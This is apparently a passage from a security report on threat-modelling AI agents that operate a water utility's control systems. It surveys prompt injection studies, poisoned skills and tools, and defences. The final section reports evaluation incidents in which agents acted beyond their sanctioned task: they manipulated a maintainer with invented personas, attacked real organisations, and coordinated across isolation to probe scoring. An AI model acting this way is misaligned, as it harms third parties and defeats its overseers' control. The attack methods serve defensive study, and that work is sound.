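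In path 4, one hour is enough for an override from the control room but not for a site visit. Lowering the alarm to 4,000 cubic metres would leave 2.5 hours at the present demand, but less than an hour and a half at the night-time demand of 200, which is still too short for a site visit. The utility would do better to install a mechanical float switch that stops the pumps at a high level, regardless of any command from the agent or SCADA.

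Paths 1 and 2 happen too fast for a person to intervene, so only an automatic limit can stop them. Path 1 comes first because it threatens people's health and an attacker only needs to be able to file a note.

CISA and its partners recommend ranking threats by likelihood and impact, using both automated data and expert judgement. Likelihood is hard to estimate for agents because published success rates for prompt injection come from tests on other systems, and few control rooms have an agent to learn from. The utility can use the access an attacker needs as a rough substitute for likelihood, since it can check that access itself.

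### Recording the assumptions

Every threat model assumes that some components can be trusted. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the same agent that MITRE investigated, lists its trusted components as the agent's core software, the hardware, the operating system, standard cryptography, the model's weights and the servers that run the model. It explicitly excludes attacks on the model's internal parameters, so readers can see that the analysis does not cover a tampered model.

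The utility should do the same for the plant. Its table assumes that demand stays near 500 cubic metres an hour, that both alarms work, that a technician is on call and that operators can start the pumps by hand. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a related idea in safety standards, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is designed for. The standards also call for a way to detect when the system has left those conditions and a safe fallback.

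Each assumption needs an owner and an event that would make it invalid. If the model provider replaces the model or the utility connects another tool, the owner reviews the affected rows again.

### What the frameworks add and miss

Published frameworks are most useful once a first table exists, as a way to find missing rows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance sort the risks of agents into five categories:

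- **Privilege:** The agent has more access than its task needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and inherits the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration:** The set-up is insecure from the start. A system might check permissions only at start-up, for instance, and then keep relying on an outdated approval.
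- **Behaviour:** The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structure:** Faults spread through connected agents and tools. One agent invents a result, and the next accepts it as true.
- **Accountability:** Nobody can reconstruct which component caused an action, because the decision passed through several agents with separate logs.

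The behaviour category covers failures that involve no attacker, such as path 6, and a conventional security review could easily miss them. Accountability affects how quickly the utility can respond, though it is not itself a path to harm. An operator who cannot tell whether the agent or an intruder stopped the pumps may spend much of the 3 hours finding out. Because the agencies wrote for IT, the utility has to identify every physical consequence itself.

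MITRE's ATT&CK for ICS catalogues attacks on industrial control systems under 12 tactics, which are the goals an attacker pursues, from initial access to impact. The two specific to plants are "Impair Process Control", which means manipulating or disabling the physical process, and "Inhibit Response Function", which means preventing safety systems and operators from responding to a failure. With the second in mind, the utility would ask, for every row, whether the attacker could also silence the alarm.

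According to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), the catalogue collects knowledge of real attackers and concentrates on Purdue levels 0 to 2 (field devices, controllers and local supervision). The utility's agent sits above those levels, in the office network. *The MITRE matrix*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), warns that users of the industrial catalogue cannot ignore the techniques attackers use in IT. Because the catalogue is based on past attacks, it will also be slow to include attacks on agents in plants, where there have been few agents to target.

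MITRE's separate catalogue for AI systems, ATLAS, fills much of that gap. Zenity, a security company that contributes to ATLAS, describes one technique in which an attacker puts malicious or inaccurate content where an agent's tools will pick it up. The false maintenance note in path 1 is an example. ATLAS is less useful for the end of the path, where a pump command changes the level of a reservoir.

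The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cautioned in May 2026 that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models might not fully capture attacks unique to agents. That criticism is already partly out of date. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, wider coverage of agents and a move to monthly releases. A threat model that cites ATLAS should therefore give the version's date.

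OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, also has a list specifically for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten entries, shown here with a possible form of each at the utility:

| Entry | Possible form at the water utility |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A maintenance note gives the agent a new goal |
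| Tool misuse | The agent uses the scheduling tool to restart the pumps every minute |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An intruder uses the agent's SCADA account |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the forecast tool contains malicious code |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script from a vendor's manual |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false stored note about the chlorine sensor affects every later run |
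| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message from a maintenance agent reports a pump as repaired |
| Cascading failures | A wrong forecast spoils the pump schedule and then the chlorine dose |
| Exploitation of human trust | A confident explanation persuades an operator to approve a high dose |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals a failed action |

Memory poisoning and exploited trust would both add rows to the utility's threat model. Sotiropoulos and colleagues link most entries to real incidents, but the incidents they name involve office assistants and programming tools, so the order of the list doesn't indicate physical risk. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its list for language models with expanded mappings to ATLAS and to the agent list, which makes the three easier to use together.

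Catalogues of attacks miss harm that arises when every part works correctly. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, was designed to find such harm. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers and then, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, works from a loss to a hazard, then to an unsafe control action, and finally to a constraint that prevents it.

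Suppose the utility has two equal pumps. To save money, the agent delays pumping until electricity becomes cheaper, letting the reservoir fall to 1,000 cubic metres. It expects to refill the reservoir at 400 cubic metres an hour. However, a maintenance crew has taken one pump out of service and recorded this correctly in a system the agent does not read. The remaining pump delivers 450 cubic metres an hour against a demand of 500, so the reservoir keeps falling and runs empty after 20 hours, even though the agent, the crew and the remaining pump have all performed as intended. The loss is the town's water supply, the hazard is a reservoir level too low to recover, and the unsafe action is the delay in pumping. One suitable constraint is that the agent must not delay pumping unless it has confirmed that both pumps are available.

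Doshi and colleagues adapt the method to language-model agents. They list the people with a stake in the system, what each of them values, and how the agent's behaviour could make them lose it. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. The leak happens even though every tool works and no attacker is involved. They also built a formal model of such an agent and searched its possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. The search soon found leaks when there were no rules on where private data could go, and found none once the rules were added. The model was small and covered an office task, and it is not yet known how well the approach would scale to a plant.

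The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec, because analysing components one by one is not enough for agents. STPA takes a lot of skilled work, and without the extension it does not describe how an attacker would get in. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* argues that a language model used to write the analysis is itself a safety-relevant system and needs its own hazard analysis.

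### Common errors

An agent contains a model that another company may host, stored notes, tool descriptions, several credentials and ordinary software, and different people can change each of these parts. Many diagrams show them all as a single trusted box. If the utility's diagram did this, paths 1 and 2 would look the same, although one needs a text filter and the other needs separate accounts.

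Engineers also tend to list numerical inputs and leave out text that reaches the model, such as tag descriptions, alarm comments, file names and error messages. A conventional controller does not use this text, so there may be no record of who can edit it.

Another mistake is to rely on an air gap, the complete separation of a control network from other networks. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, note that many SCADA networks lack encryption and strong authentication because their designers expected them to be isolated. One forgotten connection exposes everything behind it. CISA and its partners advise against buying systems whose security depends on an air gap, and name removable media as a significant way in. An agent with a hosted model removes the gap, because it must send plant data to an outside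 server and act on the reply.

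## Prompt injection: attacks through the text an agent reads

The false maintenance note at the top of the water utility's threat table is an indirect prompt injection. It works without a software flaw because the agent already has permission to change the chlorine dose.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. When a program looks up a pump in the work-order database, a well-written query fixes the command first and passes the pump's name separately. The database treats that input as a name, so an attacker who types a command there gets an empty search result.

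The software around a language model joins the operator's rules, the current request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give priority to the operator's part. However, this priority is only a tendency, and no software enforces it. The model computes its next output from the whole sequence, and tool results have to influence that output for the agent to use what it reads. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the failure in which an agent treats untrusted content as a directive.

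Separating data from instructions is especially hard with text from a plant because so much of it consists of instructions. A maintenance note might read "Do not start pump 2 until the seal is replaced", and an agent that schedules pumps should take it into account. An attacker could write a false note in exactly the same words. Even a perfect way of separating data from instructions would not show whether the writer had the authority to give the order or whether the seal was really broken.

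Developers and security specialists do not expect to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The website SuperAlign reports a similar warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers prevention impossible in general but sees fast progress in specific cases.

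### Where outside text enters a plant

An attacker can use any text that reaches the model. At the water utility, the main routes would be these:

| Text | Who can write it | Possible effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work orders and maintenance notes | Staff, contractors, anyone with their logins | Changes a dose or keeps a pump off |
| Alarm descriptions and tag names | Engineers, system integrators | Treats a real alarm as a test |
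| Vendor advisories and manuals | Suppliers, or someone posing as one | Follows a false procedure |
| Data sheets | Manufacturers, distributors | Copies a wrong limit into a work order |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool | Calls another tool that the task does not need |
| Messages from other agents | Any agent that has itself read hostile text | Acts on an invented result |

Attackers can hide instructions in tool descriptions, which staff rarely see in full. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol in *Beyond the Protocol*. The person who installs a server may see only a short summary, while the model receives the whole description, including any instructions an attacker has added below the harmless text. The server's owner can also change the description after the user has approved it. In tests on five models, attacks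 from malicious servers succeeded about 66 percent of the time on average. Those models are now old, but the protocol's trust problem does not depend on which model is used.

Hostile text can also pass through several steps before it has any effect. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a traceable code into injected text and followed it through 950 agent runs, recording whether an agent read it, saved it, passed it on and acted on it. Every model read the text, but what happened next depended on the model and on how the text reached it. A Claude model dropped the injection in all 164 cases when it summarised material for its memory, whereas 53 percent of injections succeeded with GPT-4o-mini. One DeepSeek model resisted every injection that came through memory but none that came through tool results. A utility that has tested its agent against hostile work orders therefore still needs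 to test it against hostile alarm text and hostile messages from other agents.

### A simulated control room under attack

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) tested injection on a team of five agents running a simulated nuclear power plant. A senior reactor operator had final authority. A reactor operator, a turbine operator and a field operator limited to minor actions worked under it, and a safety adviser reviewed their decisions. In each run, one language model played all five roles.

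The simulator tracks 14 process variables, such as coolant pressure and core temperature. It combines these with the state of alarms and equipment to calculate the status of six critical safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core and integrity of the containment. An attack succeeds only if the plant loses one of these functions. This test is stricter and more objective than most, since many benchmarks use another language model to judge whether a reply was harmful.

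The attacker can only send messages, and has four channels:

- An outsider sends regulatory notices, public inquiries or requests for work.
- An impostor poses as a manager or a member of the maintenance staff.
- A compromised supplier sends advisories or draft changes to procedures.
- A compromised auxiliary agent gives answers that the operators may consult.

An attack session lasts up to ten turns. The attacker can adapt each message using a short summary of what the previous one triggered, including whether a check blocked it and how many alarms are active. The attacks used false authority, urgency, gradual escalation and attempts to extract hidden instructions. Almost all successful attacks took three turns or fewer, so staff would have little time to spot a suspicious exchange.

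The simulator also has fixed rules that stayed on in every run, including those where attacks succeeded. Software, not the agents, assigns each action a level of authority based on the type of action, the equipment and the state of the plant. It blocks any attempt to bypass a safety system and sends high-impact actions to a scripted stand-in for a human approver.

For the main comparison, Lee and colleagues recorded 149 attack sessions and replayed the same messages, in the same order, to four models.

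| Model | Successful attacks, out of 149 | Rate | Most effective strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | False authority |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | False authority |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | Urgency |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | Urgency |

In 50 sessions, about a third of the total, the attack succeeded against at least one model. None succeeded against all four, and 37 succeeded against only one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap. They calculate that a panel of all four, each able to veto any action, would have stopped all 50 attacks, though they call this an upper bound.

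The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the models have separate weaknesses. If each model failed at random at its own rate, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model and almost certainly none would defeat all four, which is close to the actual result. Each model was also tested on each session only once, so the same model might fail on different sessions in a second run. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15 to 50 percent of attacks carried over from one model to others in earlier tests by the security company Gray Swan. A panel with vetoes would also refuse legitimate commands more often, which is a serious drawback in a plant where availability comes first.

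Replay is also limited because a recorded attacker cannot react to the model's answers. Lee and colleagues also ran fresh attacks against two of the models, with 574 sessions each. These succeeded in 23.7 percent of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku had the best result under replay. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers selected the 149 sessions. Even so, a utility that picked its model by replay scores could have ended up with the one that is weaker against a live attacker.

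The plant is a text simulator with no detailed reactor physics, so the results show how agents respond to pressure, not how a real reactor would behave. The tests covered only two starting conditions, steady operation and a small coolant leak. All four models are fairly small, and their developers sell or publish stronger ones.

### When a safeguard helps one model and not another

The researchers also used the fresh attacks to test two kinds of added protection. One was a set of ten checks, including a signature check on incoming messages, a two-person rule for important actions and a requirement to cite a procedure. The other was the safety adviser, which they could switch on or off. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without and with the ten checks.

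| Starting condition | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | On | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Steady operation | Off | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | On | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Off | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

The checks cut the average attack success rate on GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1 to 20.2 percent, but the rate on Haiku rose slightly, from 36.4 to 38.5 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that many of the checks work only when an agent puts its action into a recognisable form, such as a formal request or a citation. Haiku seems to have written more of its harmful steps in ordinary prose, which the checks did not catch.

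The safety adviser's effect was also uneven. In steady operation with the ten checks on, adding the adviser cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8 to 1.4 percent but raised it on Haiku from 33.3 to 43.1 percent. The logs show that the results differed because the adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and the Haiku version approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT version vetoed.

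Each percentage comes from about 72 sessions and one random seed. The drop from 18.1 to 1.4 percent means 1 attack succeeded instead of 13, which is probably more than luck. The rise from 33.3 to 43.1 percent means 31 attacks succeeded instead of 24, which luck could easily explain. The results therefore suggest that a safeguard's benefit may not carry over to another model, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguard does harm. Lee and colleagues want repeated runs before anyone relies on the largest effects. Meanwhile, operators should retest their safeguards whenever the model changes.

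### Instructions in industrial documents

The attackers in NRT-Bench could keep up a conversation, whereas someone who tampers with a data sheet has to put everything into one document. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a study from November 2026, tested that kind of attack on six tasks:

- turning a data sheet into a standard digital product record
- summarising chemical hazards from a safety data sheet
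- writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
- checking suppliers' quotes
- writing quality-control reports
- classifying goods for customs.

The injected instructions told the model to ignore part of its task, leave information out, falsify information, break the required format or leak confidential details. The researchers placed them inside the source document or at the end of the model's prompt. Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1 percent) succeeded. The success rate was 57.0 percent for instructions inside the document and 73.2 percent for those at the end of the prompt. The lower rate is more relevant to the threat from a hostile supplier, who can edit a data sheet but not the utility's software.

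Attack success depended most on the choice of model. Attacks succeeded 89.7 percent of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5 percent against Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8 percent against Mistral-7B, 55.8 percent against GPT-4o and 10.7 percent against a Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another.

Falsification was the most successful kind of attack in every task, and it worked in 97 percent of attempts on maintenance work orders. Against the Claude model, falsification succeeded 45 percent of the time, while orders to ignore the original task never worked. Watson and colleagues think this is because a request to correct a figure resembles normal work, while an order to disregard the rules stands out. A model that resists strange commands could therefore still write the wrong pressure limit into a work order, and a maintenance crew would then follow it.

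The Claude model sometimes reported the attack. In one procurement task, it flagged an instruction in the document to change the quoted price to one cent, and it kept the correct total of $11,040. In another, it warned about a confidential reference number in the document but leaked the number by repeating it in the warning.

The researchers generated the documents with language models and counted an attack as successful when certain marker text appeared in the output. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the three open models are small and old, so the overall success rate of 65.1 percent is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. But a utility that wants to keep its data on site may well choose a small open model, and for that utility the high figures are a reason for caution.

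### Poisoned skills

Many agents can now load "skills", folders of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular job. A pump manufacturer might supply one for commissioning its equipment. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) put malicious instructions into 23 otherwise legitimate skills and tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 202 combinations of attack and task.

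Agents followed plainly destructive instructions, such as deleting all files, in 8.5 percent of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.3 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Other instructions were harmful only in context, such as copying each edited file to an outside server as a "backup". Without a security policy, the agents followed between 41 and 79 percent of these, depending on the model. A warning that such transfers broke company policy generally lowered the rate, but not to zero. Attacks also worked more often when the harmful step was in a separate script, because agents often ran the script without reading it.

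Haiku was the most robust model in the destructive-skill test, but more than a third of fresh attacks on it succeeded in the simulated control room. A good score on one kind of injection evidently does not guarantee a good score on another. Newer models may also do better than those tested in *SKILL-INJECT*, which date from 2025 and early 2026.

Poisoned tools are already in circulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined more than 540,000 software components between July and October 2026 and found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 percent of the tool servers and 26 percent of the skills it flagged as suspicious. These percentages cover only flagged items, so they do not show how common poisoned tools are overall. Ox Security also sells protection against such tools.

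### How often injection succeeds against current models

The newest independent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of model safety launched in late 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's best and worst injection results. The table also includes July 2026 results that Schneier quotes from the system card (a developer's published safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

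| Model | Date of result | Compromised within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open weights) | Late 2026 | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |

The two sets of results may not use the same attacks, so the small difference between Opus 5 and the Gemini models means little. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figure for its newer GPT-6 Sol as 97.13 percent robustness against indirect injection. This implies that about 2.9 percent of attacks succeeded, but OpenAI used its own test, so the figure is not comparable with Gray Swan's.

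Attack success rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The article also reports that additional safeguards reduced the browser agent's hijacking rate from 31.5 to 0.5 percent for the later Opus 4.8. The published figures mostly describe browsing, coding and office work, so a utility cannot simply apply them to an agent that reads alarms and work orders.

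An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that older model of 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred. Someone with a contractor's login could file a hundred notes over a few months, so a utility should ask for the success rate after many attempts, not just one.

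People are also good at finding attacks that automated tests miss. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. Every model failed at least once, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). Hidden attacks are especially dangerous in a control room, because an operator who sees a normal-looking answer has no reason to check what the agent just changed.

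Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, commented on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepted that training had made attacks much harder but still advised against any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

### Training the model

Developers train models on examples of injection to teach them to ignore hostile instructions. The quality of these examples matters more than their number, according to a study by the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH (reported in Help Net Security, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026).

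The researchers ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then retrained one copy of the model on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. They tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. At worst, the copy trained on the larger set failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The copy trained on the larger set did worse in three of the four set-ups, probably because the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so the additional attacks were mostly variations of the same ones.

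The researchers then built a training system called PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard injection attacks on the trained agents succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. The agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks after retraining and did not become overcautious. The tests used small models on office tasks, but the method seems relevant to plants because a utility could collect its own examples from work orders and alarms.

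### Filtering the input

A filter scans text before it reaches the agent and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Filters that stop known attacks often fail in adaptive tests, where the attacker can keep revising the text.

Filters can also remove information the agent needs. In the same study, the filter PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19 percent of its real tasks because the filter discarded whole documents. At the utility, such a filter might reject the genuine note about pump 2 for containing an instruction, and the agent would then schedule a pump that is out of service. A safer design would hold the note for a person to read and tell the agent that information is missing.

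Some developers mark untrusted text instead of removing it. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which sets outside content apart so that the model can recognise it. Google combines filters with checks inside the model, but its *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt. Google therefore also uses fixed rules outside the model to control which web addresses an agent may open. These rules limit the damage even when the model follows the attacker's instruction.

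### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A stronger defence is to design the system so that outside text can supply facts but cannot determine which tools the agent uses. Suppose an operator asks the water utility's agent for tomorrow's pump schedule.

1. A planning model sees only the operator's request and the list of tools. It writes a fixed plan: read the reservoir level, get the demand forecast, check which pumps are available, calculate the schedule and write it.
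2. A separate model, with no access to tools, reads the maintenance notes. For each pump, it may return only "available", "out of service" or "unclear".
3. Ordinary software checks that the answer is one of those three values, puts it into the plan and carries out the steps.

If a note contains an instruction to raise the chlorine dose, the model that reads it has no tool for changing the dose, and the plan has no step that involves chlorine. This protection does not depend on either model recognising the attack.

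A related approach labels data. Software marks the contractor's note as untrusted, and anything the agent derives from it inherits the mark. The software rejects any sensitive tool call that depends on marked data. Microsoft's FIDES uses this kind of information-flow control to block indirect injection with fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

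Neither design can verify the supplied facts. A false note could still list a working pump as out of service, and the agent would schedule too little pumping. The study of industrial documents suggests that this kind of injection is the hardest for a model to resist. The utility would need to compare the note with another source, such as the pump's status signal, and a command gate could check the schedule before it reaches the pumps.

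These designs also work only if someone can set the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Schmotz and colleagues point out that skills break this condition because they are meant to give the agent new instructions while it works. Troubleshooting has the same problem. If a pump fails in an unfamiliar way, the agent may have to read a manual, follow its advice and choose the next step based on the result. For such work, the agent should only advise an operator and should have no tools that change the plant.

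If the utility also wants automatic changes, it can assign them to a second agent that never sees the manual or the notes. The two agents should exchange only numbers and fixed options, because free text could carry an injection from the first agent to the second.

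## Compromised agents and agents that exceed their task

An attacker who has an agent's password or can change the software it runs on does not need to deceive the agent with hidden instructions. Agents can also exceed their task when nobody is attacking them, as several did during security tests in 2026.

### Stolen credentials

Agents prove their identity to other systems with secret keys or tokens, which work much like passwords. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, attackers can steal these credentials when an organisation never changes them, shares one among several agents or protects them poorly.

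Of the three credentials held by the water utility's agent, the SCADA account is by far the most dangerous if stolen. An attacker who has it can do everything the agent can do to the plant, from another machine and without involving the model, so the model's resistance to prompt injection and any limits in the agent's instructions offer no protection. The key for the forecast service would let an attacker read forecasts at the utility's expense. The key for the model provider would let an attacker use up the utility's quota, which could stop the agent.

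The operator would see little evidence of the intrusion, because the SCADA log would show a valid login and a permitted command under the agent's name. The agencies warn that such logs look legitimate and delay detection, and that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss the intruder until something clearly abnormal happens. The best clue is a mismatch between the SCADA log and the agent's own log, such as a setpoint change with no matching tool call. To find it, the utility has to keep both logs and store the agent's log where the intruder cannot edit it. Short-lived credentials also help, because a stolen one soon stops working.

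An attacker can sometimes use the agent's permissions without stealing anything, by asking the agent to do something the attacker isn't permitted to do. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. In the agencies' example, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. At the utility, a clerk who may only request reports could ask the agent to change the pump schedule, and the SCADA log would record the change under the agent's name instead of the clerk's.

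### Tampering with the agent's parts

An agent depends on a machine, a model, stored notes, software libraries and tool servers, often from different suppliers. What an attacker gains depends on which of these they change.

| Part | What the attacker gains | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Host machine | The keys stored on it, the plant data passing through it, and control over tool calls | Normal answers on the screen, but different commands arriving at SCADA |
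| Model | Influence over every decision, perhaps only in conditions the attacker chose | Probably nothing in ordinary tests |
| Memory | Influence that lasts after the attacker has lost access | The same odd decision in run after run |
| Software library | A way to run code with the agent's permissions | New network connections or changed files after an update |
| Tool server | Control over what the agent reads and what its commands become | Values that disagree with the SCADA display |

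The host is the most valuable target because it gives access to most of the others. Suppose the model proposes a normal chlorine dose and an intruder's program on the host doubles the number before sending it on. The model's output was correct, so testing or retraining the model would not help. The utility could detect the change by comparing the model's output with the command that SCADA received. It could also use attestation to verify that the host is running the expected software.

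A tampered model is harder to find. If the utility runs the model on its own hardware, it can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the developer published. This detects whether someone swapped the file after its release, but not whether the model was already harmful. With a hosted model, the utility cannot inspect the file and has to rely on the provider.

Memory and tool servers can also give an agent false numbers rather than malicious instructions. If an attacker changes a pump's stored capacity from 450 to 900 cubic metres an hour, the agent will schedule too few hours of pumping. A filter that looks for suspicious language would let the number through.

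An agent that uses other developers' libraries and tools is exposed to those developers' security weaknesses. In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without reviewing the component's permissions. An attacker takes over the component and, because the system still relies on approvals granted at start-up, can use the agent's account-management functions. The attacker then moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is invented, but a utility that adds a forecasting or maintenance tool to its agent could make the same mistakes.

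### How a compromise spreads

Agents that work together usually accept one another's messages. The agencies point out that an attacker who compromises one agent also affects any agent that fully trusts it. For this reason, Al-Refai and colleagues want developers to evaluate the trust between agents separately from each agent's reliability. They also note that many multi-agent systems have a shared memory, which gives all the agents the same information about the situation. A false entry there can reach every agent at once.

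Suppose the utility adds a maintenance agent that records which pumps are available. It has no access to the pumps, so the utility gives it little protection. An attacker takes it over and marks a working pump as out of service. The scheduling agent reads the record and stops using the pump, and a third agent tells the operator that capacity is low. The operator may take the agreement among the three agents as confirmation, although it all stems from one false entry. To find the cause, someone has to trace the entry back to the agent that wrote it.

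Connections that stay open can have a similar effect. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had AI models attack a mock factory built in its laboratory. One model found a SCADA gateway with open, authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every programmable logic controller (PLC) the model had identified, so control of the gateway gave access to all 14. An agent with permanent sessions to many PLCs would be just as attractive to an attacker.

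### Agents that leave their task without an attacker

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents acting outside their task during a hacking exercise. The exercise ran on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

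Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent events.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. If the attempt had succeeded, it would have been a supply-chain attack of the kind that could reach a plant through a software library. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

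The limit on the agents' task failed. It existed mainly as text. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that belonged to the exercise and several systems that were off limits. AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents to stay off the rest of the internet or to avoid manipulating people. The agents did not break out of the virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

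On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July and gone unnoticed for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nothing was tracking the agents' actions as they happened.

AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. That does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents that had everything they needed also broke the rules. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how likely such behaviour is outside this kind of test.

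CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* mentions similar incidents at other organisations, including a private security tester and earlier cases reported by OpenAI and Anthropic. In the largest case, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

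Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had misconfigured these evaluations and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

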